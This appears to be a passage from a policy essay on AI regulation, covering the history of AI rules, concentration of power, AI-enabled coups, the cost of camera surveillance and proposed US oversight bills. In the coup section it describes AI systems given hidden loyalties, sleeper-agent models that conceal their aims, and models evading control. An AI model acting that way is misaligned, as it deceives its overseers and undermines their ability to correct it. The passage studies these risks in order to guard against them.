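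Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, explains that inspectors could remain so specialised because a nuclear weapons programme gives them definite things to look for. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, though inspectors can still look for suspicious DNA orders or for a country that vaccinates its own population before an attack. Inspectors who can't find the dangerous object have more reason to start watching people. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to detect, which is too pessimistic about the largest training runs but fairly accurate about small ones.

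American regulation of commercial spaceflight has stayed narrow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches to protect people on the ground, but since 2004 the law has largely barred it from setting rules for the safety of people on board, except in response to serious accidents or near misses. The ban was meant to last eight years. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up in flight, killing one of its pilots, yet Congress extended the ban in 2015, and it now runs until 2028. The case counts against the idea that safety agencies always expand after accidents, although the death of one professional test pilot is not a national disaster.

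The main difference between the FAA and the NSA is probably who knew about the power and could object. Space companies knew the limits on the FAA and lobbied to keep them. Those limits may favour the companies too much, since passengers have a much weaker lobby. Phone customers could not object to a programme they had never heard of, and the secret court normally heard only from the government. The wording of the laws also mattered. A law that says what an agency may not regulate is hard to stretch, but the NSA relied on the word "relevant", which can cover almost anything. Nuclear inspectors fall between these extremes, since they look for a specific material and governments have agreed to let them in.

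A public registry of large chip clusters would be more like the FAA and nuclear examples, because it would apply to companies that know the rules and can afford lawyers. A system for reading what people ask AI models would be more like the phone records case, especially if the details were secret. These few cases can't show which difference matters most, but they are a reason to worry more about secret monitoring of users than about a public registry of chips.

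### AI rules up to spring 2026

AI regulation mostly weakened in its first few years. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, so it seemed a fairly good candidate for a control that would persist and grow. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

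The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test models, survived the repeal. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead of closing it. Higgs would expect a remnant like this, but an office that tests models by agreement is a very small one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky. Supporters of regulation tried again, as critics would predict, but with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

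In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Koonin writes that in March 2026 the administration proposed that Congress set a uniform national standard. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 remained in force. The order also shows that deregulation can centralise control, because it tried to shift decisions from fifty state legislatures to the federal executive.

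The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. One reason it gave was that businesses were struggling to prepare because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay was not aimed at the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. It is therefore weaker evidence than the headlines suggested that Europe is retreating from the rules closest to catastrophic risk.

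Only the 2023 order was a working AI rule that a government repealed. The veto stopped a bill that had never become law, and the other two measures tried to block or postpone rules. Even so, the overall pattern does not fit a steady move towards stricter control, because regulators had strong momentum in 2023 and two years later were mostly defending existing rules.

Koonin thinks limits on AI are hard to sustain because so many people benefit from the technology. A ban on nuclear weapons mainly upsets the people who build them, whereas limits on AI would upset oncologists, farmers and software developers. He expects governments to eventually abandon these limits, much as they have failed to meet their climate targets. If he is right, AI rules are more likely to be too weak than to grow out of control.

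The rules that governments abandoned were also easy to abandon. They were new, few people depended on them, and nobody had yet died in a disaster they might have prevented. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. It would be much harder to repeal a statute enforced by an established agency with thousands of employees.

### After a disaster

The turn in US policy in June 2026 followed the announcement of a model with dangerous abilities, not a disaster. A disaster would presumably have a larger effect. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, and only one senator voted against it.

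In the imaginary vote on chips, a disaster that changed the minds of 13% of voters would raise support for immediate monitoring from 42% to 55%, enough for it to pass even without a registry. This weakens the slippery-slope claim for the case that worries people most, since the modest rule wouldn't have caused the stricter one. But a registry would let a frightened government act faster, because officials would already know where the chips were. That might save lives if the danger were real, though it would also give people less time to object to a false alarm.

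Rules made in fear may also be bad at controlling AI. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a short story in which a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies and ban people from connecting more than a handful of H100s. Researchers move to India and Australia, American influence declines, and within four years the world is back where it started, except that less cautious countries now lead. The author doesn't expect this exact outcome. Other governments might also copy the ban, particularly if a real disaster had frightened them too. Still, a draconian law can fail to produce central control, because it may drive the work somewhere else.

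The closest research is on terrorism. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, considers three ways attacks might damage democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive security apparatus, and populist politics that treats opponents as illegitimate. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If AI disasters have similar effects, a formal emergency may be less dangerous than the permanent agencies and habits it leaves behind.

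An AI emergency also has no obvious end. A war stops when somebody surrenders, and most Covid restrictions became pointless as people gained immunity. The pandemic is a partial counterexample to the ratchet. Econlib's summary of Higgs was pessimistic about it, but lockdowns ended, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. If a dangerous model has spread to thousands of computers, nobody can be sure that every copy is gone, so a government could honestly say every year that the danger remained.

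How long the controls lasted would therefore depend a great deal on who felt their effects. If a government restricted the models that doctors and programmers use every day, Koonin's coalition would probably force it to relent, as the public did with lockdowns. If it only kept a copy of what people typed, most users would not notice and might never complain. The NSA collected phone records for years without most people noticing.

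## Where power gathers without such rules

Whether a rule centralises control depends on what would have happened without it. Critics of regulation usually compare a proposed rule with the present, in which several companies sell similar models and anyone can download others for free. Supporters tend to compare it with a forecast of the 2030s, in which one company or government has far more capable AI than anyone else. An agency that could block new models would concentrate power compared with today, but might disperse it compared with that forecast. Two people can therefore agree on everything the agency would do and still disagree about whether it centralises control.

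Governments would also keep their existing powers if no new AI rules were passed. In 2026 US officials used export controls and procurement law against Anthropic without any AI statute. A fair comparison between regulating AI and not regulating it has to include those older powers and whatever AI adds to them.

### A race between companies

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the controls in MIRI's draft treaty for authoritarian ends, but they think the present course is much worse. They expect that if a private company with little public oversight built a superintelligence that followed orders, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. Those people would have economic, military or technological power that nobody could match, and might keep it permanently.

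Scher and colleagues don't derive this number. It presumably means a chief executive, a few colleagues and perhaps some officials, which is a reasonable guess about who would give the orders, but it isn't an estimate of how likely the situation is. Dictatorship would come about this way only if a company builds superintelligence, people keep control of it, one group gets too far ahead for anyone to restrain, and that group uses its lead to rule. Probabilities of 50%, 50%, 40% and 25% for these steps, each given the ones before, make the chance of dictatorship 2.5%, while 80% for each step makes it 41%. Nobody has evidence that would rule out either answer.

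MIRI's other views complicate its reply. Scher and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. If they are right, the one to ten people wouldn't control the superintelligence either, so dictatorship is mostly a risk if MIRI is wrong about alignment. Someone more optimistic about alignment should worry more about who controls the AI, though they also have less reason to want a halt.

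I think the better argument for MIRI's side is about the kind of power involved.

Officials who enforced a halt could stop other people's training runs, but they wouldn't have a superintelligence of their own, so voters, courts and soldiers could still resist them. But the United States and China would initially govern the agreement, and a halt lasting decades would give both governments time to find other uses for the monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow mandates, transparency and controls shared between countries. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. That makes the new powers less novel, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks the existing ones go too far.

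The AI Futures Project has a similar fear. In *AI 2040*, it predicts that if the companies do align their AI, a tiny group or even one person will control the world's only army of superintelligences "for some months". The superintelligences will then offer their owners options, some of which amount to taking over the world. Yet the project doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead.

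These two predictions are compatible if AI makes research much faster. A company that is three months ahead today has a somewhat better model than its rivals. If AI sped up everybody's research tenfold, the same three months would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. There is no precedent to show whether that lead would be enough to overpower a government.

Scott Alexander describes a more ordinary way to win in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. One company might dominate AI as Google dominates search, except that it would collect all the income that now goes to workers worldwide and could use it to buy more and more of the rest of the economy. Its government would presumably intervene eventually. The two might then merge, the government might seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government.

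To gain power this way, a company needs a lasting advantage as well as a good product. If three companies sold equally capable AI workers, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them, and customers would keep most of the gains.

Few companies compete to build the most advanced AI. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One reason there are so few is the cost of computing. At Alexander's price of $40,000 per H100 chip, a company would spend $4 billion on 100,000 of them, excluding buildings and electricity. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of competitors further.

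Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, predicts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that many companies will compete at every layer of the supply chain, with others matching today's frontier within about 12 months. He agrees that if a single organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, it shouldn't be a private company. He and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree mainly about how big the leader's advantage will be.

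Plan A is meant to keep that advantage small. Companies would publish their research, and governments would hold everyone below a common ceiling while others caught up. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. The leader would then own between 10% of the ten companies' computing power, if all ten were equal, and 31%, if the other nine each had exactly a quarter as much as the leader.

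Plan A would spread AI production among more companies and leave power much less concentrated than in a world with one winner, but the United States and China would still decide how fast everyone could go. Alexander hopes that Congress would share in that control, and that a decade of slow, public development would give democratic institutions time to protect themselves, but he doesn't claim to know whether the plan would work.

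He also says people who reject the plan should explain how they would stop tech companies from gaining too much power. Patel would rely on competition, which has no downside if he is right about the size of the lead but fails badly if he is wrong.

### What a coup would need

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use a lead in AI to seize a country. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Patel's example is the night in 1989 when East German border guards declined to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. AI that could do the guards' job would remove this protection.

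Forethought describes three dangers:

- Open loyalty: a president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey him. If its training didn't make clear whether the law or the president came first, it might carry out an illegal order.
- Secret loyalty: a chief executive could tell the company's AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until some of these systems were running weapons.
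- Exclusive access: a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

Some of the steps towards a coup rest on evidence, while others are forecasts:

| Step | Evidence so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Few organisations lead | Three companies had topped GPQA Diamond by April 2025 | One gains a lead that nobody can close |
| Insiders have better AI than the public | Companies use models internally for months before release | A handful of people have sole access to superhuman AI |
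| AI hides a loyalty | Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act | The loyalty survives expert audits and spreads to later models |
| AI replaces people who might refuse | Armies use AI under human operators | Robots and drones replace enough soldiers |
| A small force is enough | Some past coups needed only a few battalions | An automated force could do the same in a stable democracy |

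Forethought wrote that all three dangers required AI far more capable than that of 2025, when hidden loyalties were basic and easy to discover. AI has since taken over more of the research at leading companies, which makes the forecasts about research somewhat less speculative. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a test in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected their papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on messier ones. A coup is an extremely messy task, though parts of it, such as breaking into a computer, are easy to check.

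Exclusive access can also come from caution. Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos to the public because of its hacking abilities. No law required this decision, and it was probably sensible, but it left a powerful tool with a small group of people. As models become more dangerous, responsible companies will face this choice more often.

Forethought recommends that companies tell outsiders what their models can do and share access to them with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. It thinks such measures could make the risk of a coup very low, although a leader planning one might remove them first. Many of these measures are regulations, so people who fear both coups and regulators will have to decide which rules they can accept.

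### The price of watching everybody

A government doesn't need a coup, or superintelligence, to use AI against its citizens. The arithmetic behind Patel's estimate for watching America's security cameras is easy to check:

- There are about 100 million cameras. One frame every ten seconds is about 3.15 million frames per camera in a year.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, each camera produces 3.15 billion tokens.
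- A fairly good open model costs 10 cents per million tokens of input, so each camera costs $315 a year.
- All 100 million cameras cost $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

The next table applies Patel's tenfold yearly fall in price, the 40-fold fall in the price per token that Alexander reports, and a threefold fall as a cautious case:

| Years from now | Threefold fall | Tenfold fall | 40-fold fall |
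|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 1 | $10.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $790 million |
| 2 | $3.5 billion | $315 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $1.2 billion | $32 million | $0.5 million |

Patel counts only the cost of the model's input. If the model also wrote 50 tokens about each frame, at 40 cents per million tokens, the first year's bill would rise by a fifth. A bigger omission is the cost of collecting the pictures. If each one takes up 100 kilobytes and moving a gigabyte costs one cent, transmission would cost about $315 million a year, as much as the analysis would cost after two tenfold price falls. The total would fall more slowly after that, but a rich government could easily afford it.

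False alarms might be a bigger obstacle. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a model that raised a false alarm once in every million frames would raise 864,000 a day. If each took a minute to dismiss, dismissing them all would take 1,800 people eight hours. At one false alarm in every 10,000 frames, it would take 180,000 people. The government would also have to get access to the cameras, many of which belong to shops and households.

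Patel's estimate is too low for a complete surveillance system, but he is right that the cost of understanding the pictures won't protect people for long. American law gives them little protection either. As Patel notes, agencies can legally buy data that people share with a bank or email provider.

AI safety rules would do little to prevent this surveillance. If one H100 could read 25,000 tokens a second, watching all the cameras would take about 400,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the computing power that Plan A's scenario has for the start of 2029. Even MIRI's halt would let people keep running existing models, which can already describe a picture, though it would probably slow the fall in price by restricting research and better chips. Rules that only counted chips would make little difference to surveillance, but any that gave officials access to what people type would make it easier.

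### A single state-run project

Some people want the government to build the most advanced AI itself. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that letting a startup develop superintelligence was like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

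The practical case for centralizing AGI development is about preventing theft and racing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help. It also notes that a single project could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it.

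If five companies each independently have a 10% chance of ignoring a serious warning, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will, compared with 10% for a single project. But if the single project ignores the warning, there will be no other developer of similar ability to notice. The project would still be racing against China, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that fear of falling behind could tempt it to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

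She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. She proposes seven safety features in case a government starts one:

- Reporting: technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Staff who disagree can remain anonymous and have somebody else argue their case.
- Pauses: any member of the technical staff can halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses need more senior approval. The president can order a halt too.
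- A board: Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject major steps. The riskiest ones need a supermajority.
- Audit: internal auditors examine how the project handles risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- Geopolitics: a special division follows rival countries and plans for crises, including stolen weights and a power grab from within.
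- Verification: a team develops ways to check compliance with a future international agreement.
- Automated research: the board limits what AI may do in the project's own research and requires more oversight as the work speeds up.

Most of these features would help prevent accidents but would do less to stop a government from misusing a model that worked perfectly. A technician could halt a training run that looked dangerous, but couldn't stop the president from using the finished system against his opponents. The board is the best protection because its authority would come from Congress, but its members would need the courage to use that authority.

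When the developer belongs to the government, an important check on the government's power disappears. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue because it was a separate organisation with its own money and lawyers. Inside a state project, the same dispute would be between an official and their superiors, and the public might never hear about it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI to others, and would have closer ties to the White House. A government could promise to share access and accept checks, but it could break those promises more easily than a company could ignore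 its competitors.

Forethought doubts that the benefits are large enough to make up for this. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, but spies would try harder to break into them. Pooling America's computing power might increase its lead over China, but China might respond by pooling its own. Regulation could also reduce reckless racing between companies without merging them.

Forethought is very uncertain about this and says nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its conclusion depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Scher and colleagues consider even 10% unacceptable. Someone who thought catastrophe much more likely might accept a lot of concentrated power to reduce it, if a single project would be more careful.

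Forethought doesn't think a single project is inevitable either. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also make the leading project sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one (effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods). If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the buyers would be about a year behind. That might be close enough for ordinary competition, but not if AI were rapidly improving itself.

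In another paper, *AGI and World Government*, Forethought prefers a project led by several democratic governments under temporary arrangements if the first AGI project might in effect become a world government. This doesn't contradict its doubts about merging, because if the winner would rule everybody, who wins matters more than how many competitors there were at the start.

Patel agrees with Aschenbrenner that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but doesn't see why the Pentagon would be any better. He also thinks AI is less like the atomic bomb than like industrialisation, which produced terrible weapons but didn't lead free countries to put every factory under state control.

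### Spreading AI and strengthening defences

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping AI in a few hands. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience the most neglected. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years.

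If they are right, Alexander's winning company will have trouble taking over the economy, because hospitals, banks and governments won't hand over their work to it quickly. The delay gives competitors time to catch up and legislatures time to act. The argument is a weaker answer to the fear of a coup, since a group that hacks into military systems doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise.

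Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. But Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to helping society withstand AI's effects. That money could fund a lot of useful work, but it also gives a foundation tied to a leading AI company a large say in how society protects itself from AI.

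Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for a similar approach that he calls d/acc, roughly "defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect everyone without putting anybody in charge, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. But in January 2025 even he wanted an emergency brake, in case milder measures failed, that could cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures from several international bodies every week, and the signatures would work for all of the chips or none. This would prevent anyone from using the brake to punish one company, but whoever controlled the signatures would still have enormous power.

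Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim but don't think it is enough, for three reasons. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Attackers may have the advantage at first even where defence eventually wins, because AI that can break into computer systems may arrive before anyone has used AI to secure them all. Superintelligence might also invent entirely new weapons. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one dangerous technology will be too hard to defend against.

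Whether the word "overwhelmingly" is justified depends on how many such technologies there are. If ten independent technologies each had a 20% chance of defeating every defence, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did. With only two, the chance would be 36%. Nobody knows how many there are or how likely each is to defeat every defence, but the argument is worrying even if it is uncertain, since one failure could be enough.

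Defenders can get a head start if they have a dangerous model before everyone else does. In 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to replace old equipment in every hospital and power station. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender, so even this form of resilience temporarily concentrates power.

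Another problem with wide distribution is that governments can download models too. Patel expects that if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to help with mass surveillance, officials could use an open-weight model instead within a year or so, since taking notes on a camera feed doesn't require the best model. He also doubts that citizens could use AI to watch their government as effectively as it could watch them, because AI adds to the power people already have, and the government already has the police and the army.

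Distributing AI widely therefore protects people better against a coup than against surveillance by their own government. A small group would find it much harder to seize a country if its opponents had equally good AI. But a government that already holds power legally and wants to watch its citizens more closely benefits from cheap, widely available models as much as anyone. The only remedy Patel offers is laws and social norms that forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance, censorship and control. Such laws would restrict officials rather than developers, and would be needed whether or not anybody regulated AI for safety.

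## Designing national oversight that limits the regulator

Legislators can attach conditions to the government's power over dangerous AI models, but a condition that restrains a dishonest official usually slows down an honest one too. Two imaginary cases illustrate how much. In the pretext case, a president wants to hold back a new model because its maker has criticised him. His officials call it a hacking danger, although it is no more dangerous than competing models. In the emergency case, a model has been on sale for two days when outside testers discover a simple trick that makes it write working attacks on hospital computers. Criminals will probably find the trick within a week.

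### What legislators have passed and proposed

American states have mostly chosen disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits, and IAPP's *A View from DC* treats them as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states.

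Under laws like these, a regulator couldn't use the pretext to block a model's release, because companies don't need permission to release one. For the same reason, a state that heard about the hospital attacks would largely have to rely on the company to withdraw the model.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 would let the federal government stop AI models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident.

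Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act has become law. The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Londoño's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) points out that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill the next Congress passes.

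Dario Amodei would give the government more power than either bill does. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and promised substantial money to support its proposals.

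Amodei wants the law to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though the essay doesn't explain how. His company has an interest in such a law. It would have to take the tests, but it can afford them more easily than a challenger can, and it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when he wrote.

By contrast, before he joined the White House, Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Nobody would get a new power to stop a model.

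| Design | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | When the order would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Nobody has a special power to | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | After 45 days at first, then after renewable periods of 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | That a listed kind of incident has happened | No set date |
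| Amodei's proposal | The government | An unacceptable risk in one of four areas, in light of an outside test | Not specified in the essay |
| Ball's framework | Nobody, but a private body could withdraw its certificate | Failure to meet that body's standards | Not applicable |

### A closed list of risks

If the law lists the dangers that justify an order, officials can't invent new ones. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving help with certain weapons beyond what is publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The president couldn't use this list against a chatbot for calling his tariffs a mistake. He could still claim that it posed a hacking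 danger, but experts could contradict that technical claim.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. So the secretary arguably has to show only that a material risk exists today, not that an attack is near, and that may be true of every frontier model that is good at finding software flaws. Congress could instead require the secretary to show that serious harm is likely within, say, 30 days unless somebody stops the model. An honest official could easily meet that standard in the hospital case.

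The Kill Switch Act applies only after something has gone wrong, which makes it look stricter, but one of its triggers is a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes a system that disobeys its developer or operator in a "high-stakes context". If a military agency counts as an operator, a model's refusal to help with surveillance might qualify. Dwarkesh Patel feared that the term "autonomy risk" would be abused in a very similar way.

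The same bill would probably fail in the emergency. Discoveries made in structured testing don't count as incidents, so the secretary might have to wait until the attacks had killed ten people or caused $100 million of damage. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that could exempt a model that has been on sale for two days. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, and Broadband Breakfast notes that even that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

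A closed list of risks works worst when a danger arises that nobody listed. Amodei says, from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policies, that a rigid list can lead to requirements that hardly matter taking up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks go unmentioned. His own fourth category avoids this by being broad, but that breadth is open to abuse. Any model that is good at programming speeds up AI research, so an official who wanted to block one could nearly always find a reason. Amodei also expects that stricter measures may become necessary and wants to lay the foundations for them now, which is unlikely to reassure people who fear a slide towards centralised control.

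The FRONTIER Act contains an unusual protection against such a slide. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise this threshold but never lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller models. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. If the hospital-hacking model were also below the threshold, the commerce secretary couldn't use the new emergency power and would have to rely on export controls or persuasion. A threshold based partly on tested abilities would cover such a model, but it would give officials more discretion over which companies the law applied to. The Kill Switch Act already gives officials plenty of discretion, since it requires the homeland security secretary to make yearly updates to the definitions of who and what it covers.

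### Published standards and written reasons

A published test makes favouritism easier to see, because anybody can ask why one model failed and a similar one passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the secretary has published methods relevant to a decision, officials must apply them and attach the results to the final order. But the emergency section doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, and a secretary who publishes none has less to comply with. Congress could fix this by allowing a final order only where a published method exists.

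That rule would be a problem in the emergency, because a test written last year may not cover a trick discovered yesterday. The bill sensibly lets the secretary issue a provisional order before a technical assessment. Publishing tests also helps companies train models to pass them, and sometimes helps attackers. Officials could reduce both risks by publishing the method and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret.

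Written reasons take less work. An emergency order would have to state where the danger comes from, what the company may not do, and what would have to change for the secretary to lift the order. The public got no such explanation for Fable in 2026. Officials who understood the hospital trick could describe it in writing in an afternoon.

The pretext would be even harder to defend if the secretary also had to list comparable models on the market and explain why the order didn't cover them. The bill doesn't require this. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might get no official explanation for the first 45 days. Four congressional committees would get a copy of the provisional order within three days, with a statement of the preliminary reasons.

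People inside the government or the company may know that the written reasons are false. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. A reporting channel would help in both cases, because a government tester might reveal that the rival's model had passed, and a company engineer might reveal the hospital trick before outsiders found it.

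### Outside auditors and who chooses them

The FRONTIER Act would require two levels of auditing:

- A developer of frontier models with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outsider every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework.
- One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months and also examines how the company uses its models internally.

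*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, explains that the sponsors tied these duties to research spending to spare smaller companies. A verifier's report goes to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't negotiate over the wording first. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours.

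Good auditors would help in both imaginary cases, unlike most other safeguards. The president's officials would have to explain why they disagreed with a favourable report from a few months earlier. In the emergency, an independent auditor would already know the model well and have access to it, and might confirm the hospital trick in hours. The drawbacks are mostly the expense and the exposure of company secrets. Industry critics complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

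Supporters of the bill particularly like the idea of several verifiers competing. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensing verifiers lets the methods improve without Congress having to write technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, adds that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work turns out to be poor. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper, which develops the idea of competition much further:

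- A commission, with some members appointed by Congress and some by the president, licenses private regulators. It judges their technical competence and independence, and it has no broad power to make rules.
- An AI developer may choose one of these regulators, which sets standards and audits the developer every year.
- In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model can't sue the developer, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
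- If a private regulator does its job badly, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits.

Competition between regulators could easily weaken standards, because each company chooses its own regulator. A strict regulator that delays a profitable model may lose the customer to a more lenient one, which gives other regulators a reason to relax too. Competition weakened standards in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds.

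Ball relies on the last rule to prevent this. Suppose that a lenient regulator saves each client $20 million a year, and that protection from lawsuits is worth $1 billion to each client. A client then gains from leniency as long as the yearly chance of losing the protection is below 2%. If each client has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a disaster that makes the regulator lose its licence, the chance of losing the protection is about 1.5% with three clients and 2.5% with five, so the fifth client would do better to go elsewhere.

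But the commission has to be willing to carry out its threat to revoke a lenient regulator's licence. If that regulator had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits at once, and officials would be tempted to find a milder punishment. The threat also depends on companies caring about a disaster that may be years away. And since the system is voluntary, a company that finds every regulator too strict can stay out and accept the risk of being sued.

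The FRONTIER Act removes the last problem by making verification compulsory for the biggest companies. It also generally requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and the developer had ignored it. But the Act protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a careless verifier risks little except its licence. Officials could stop companies from seeking out lenient verifiers by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

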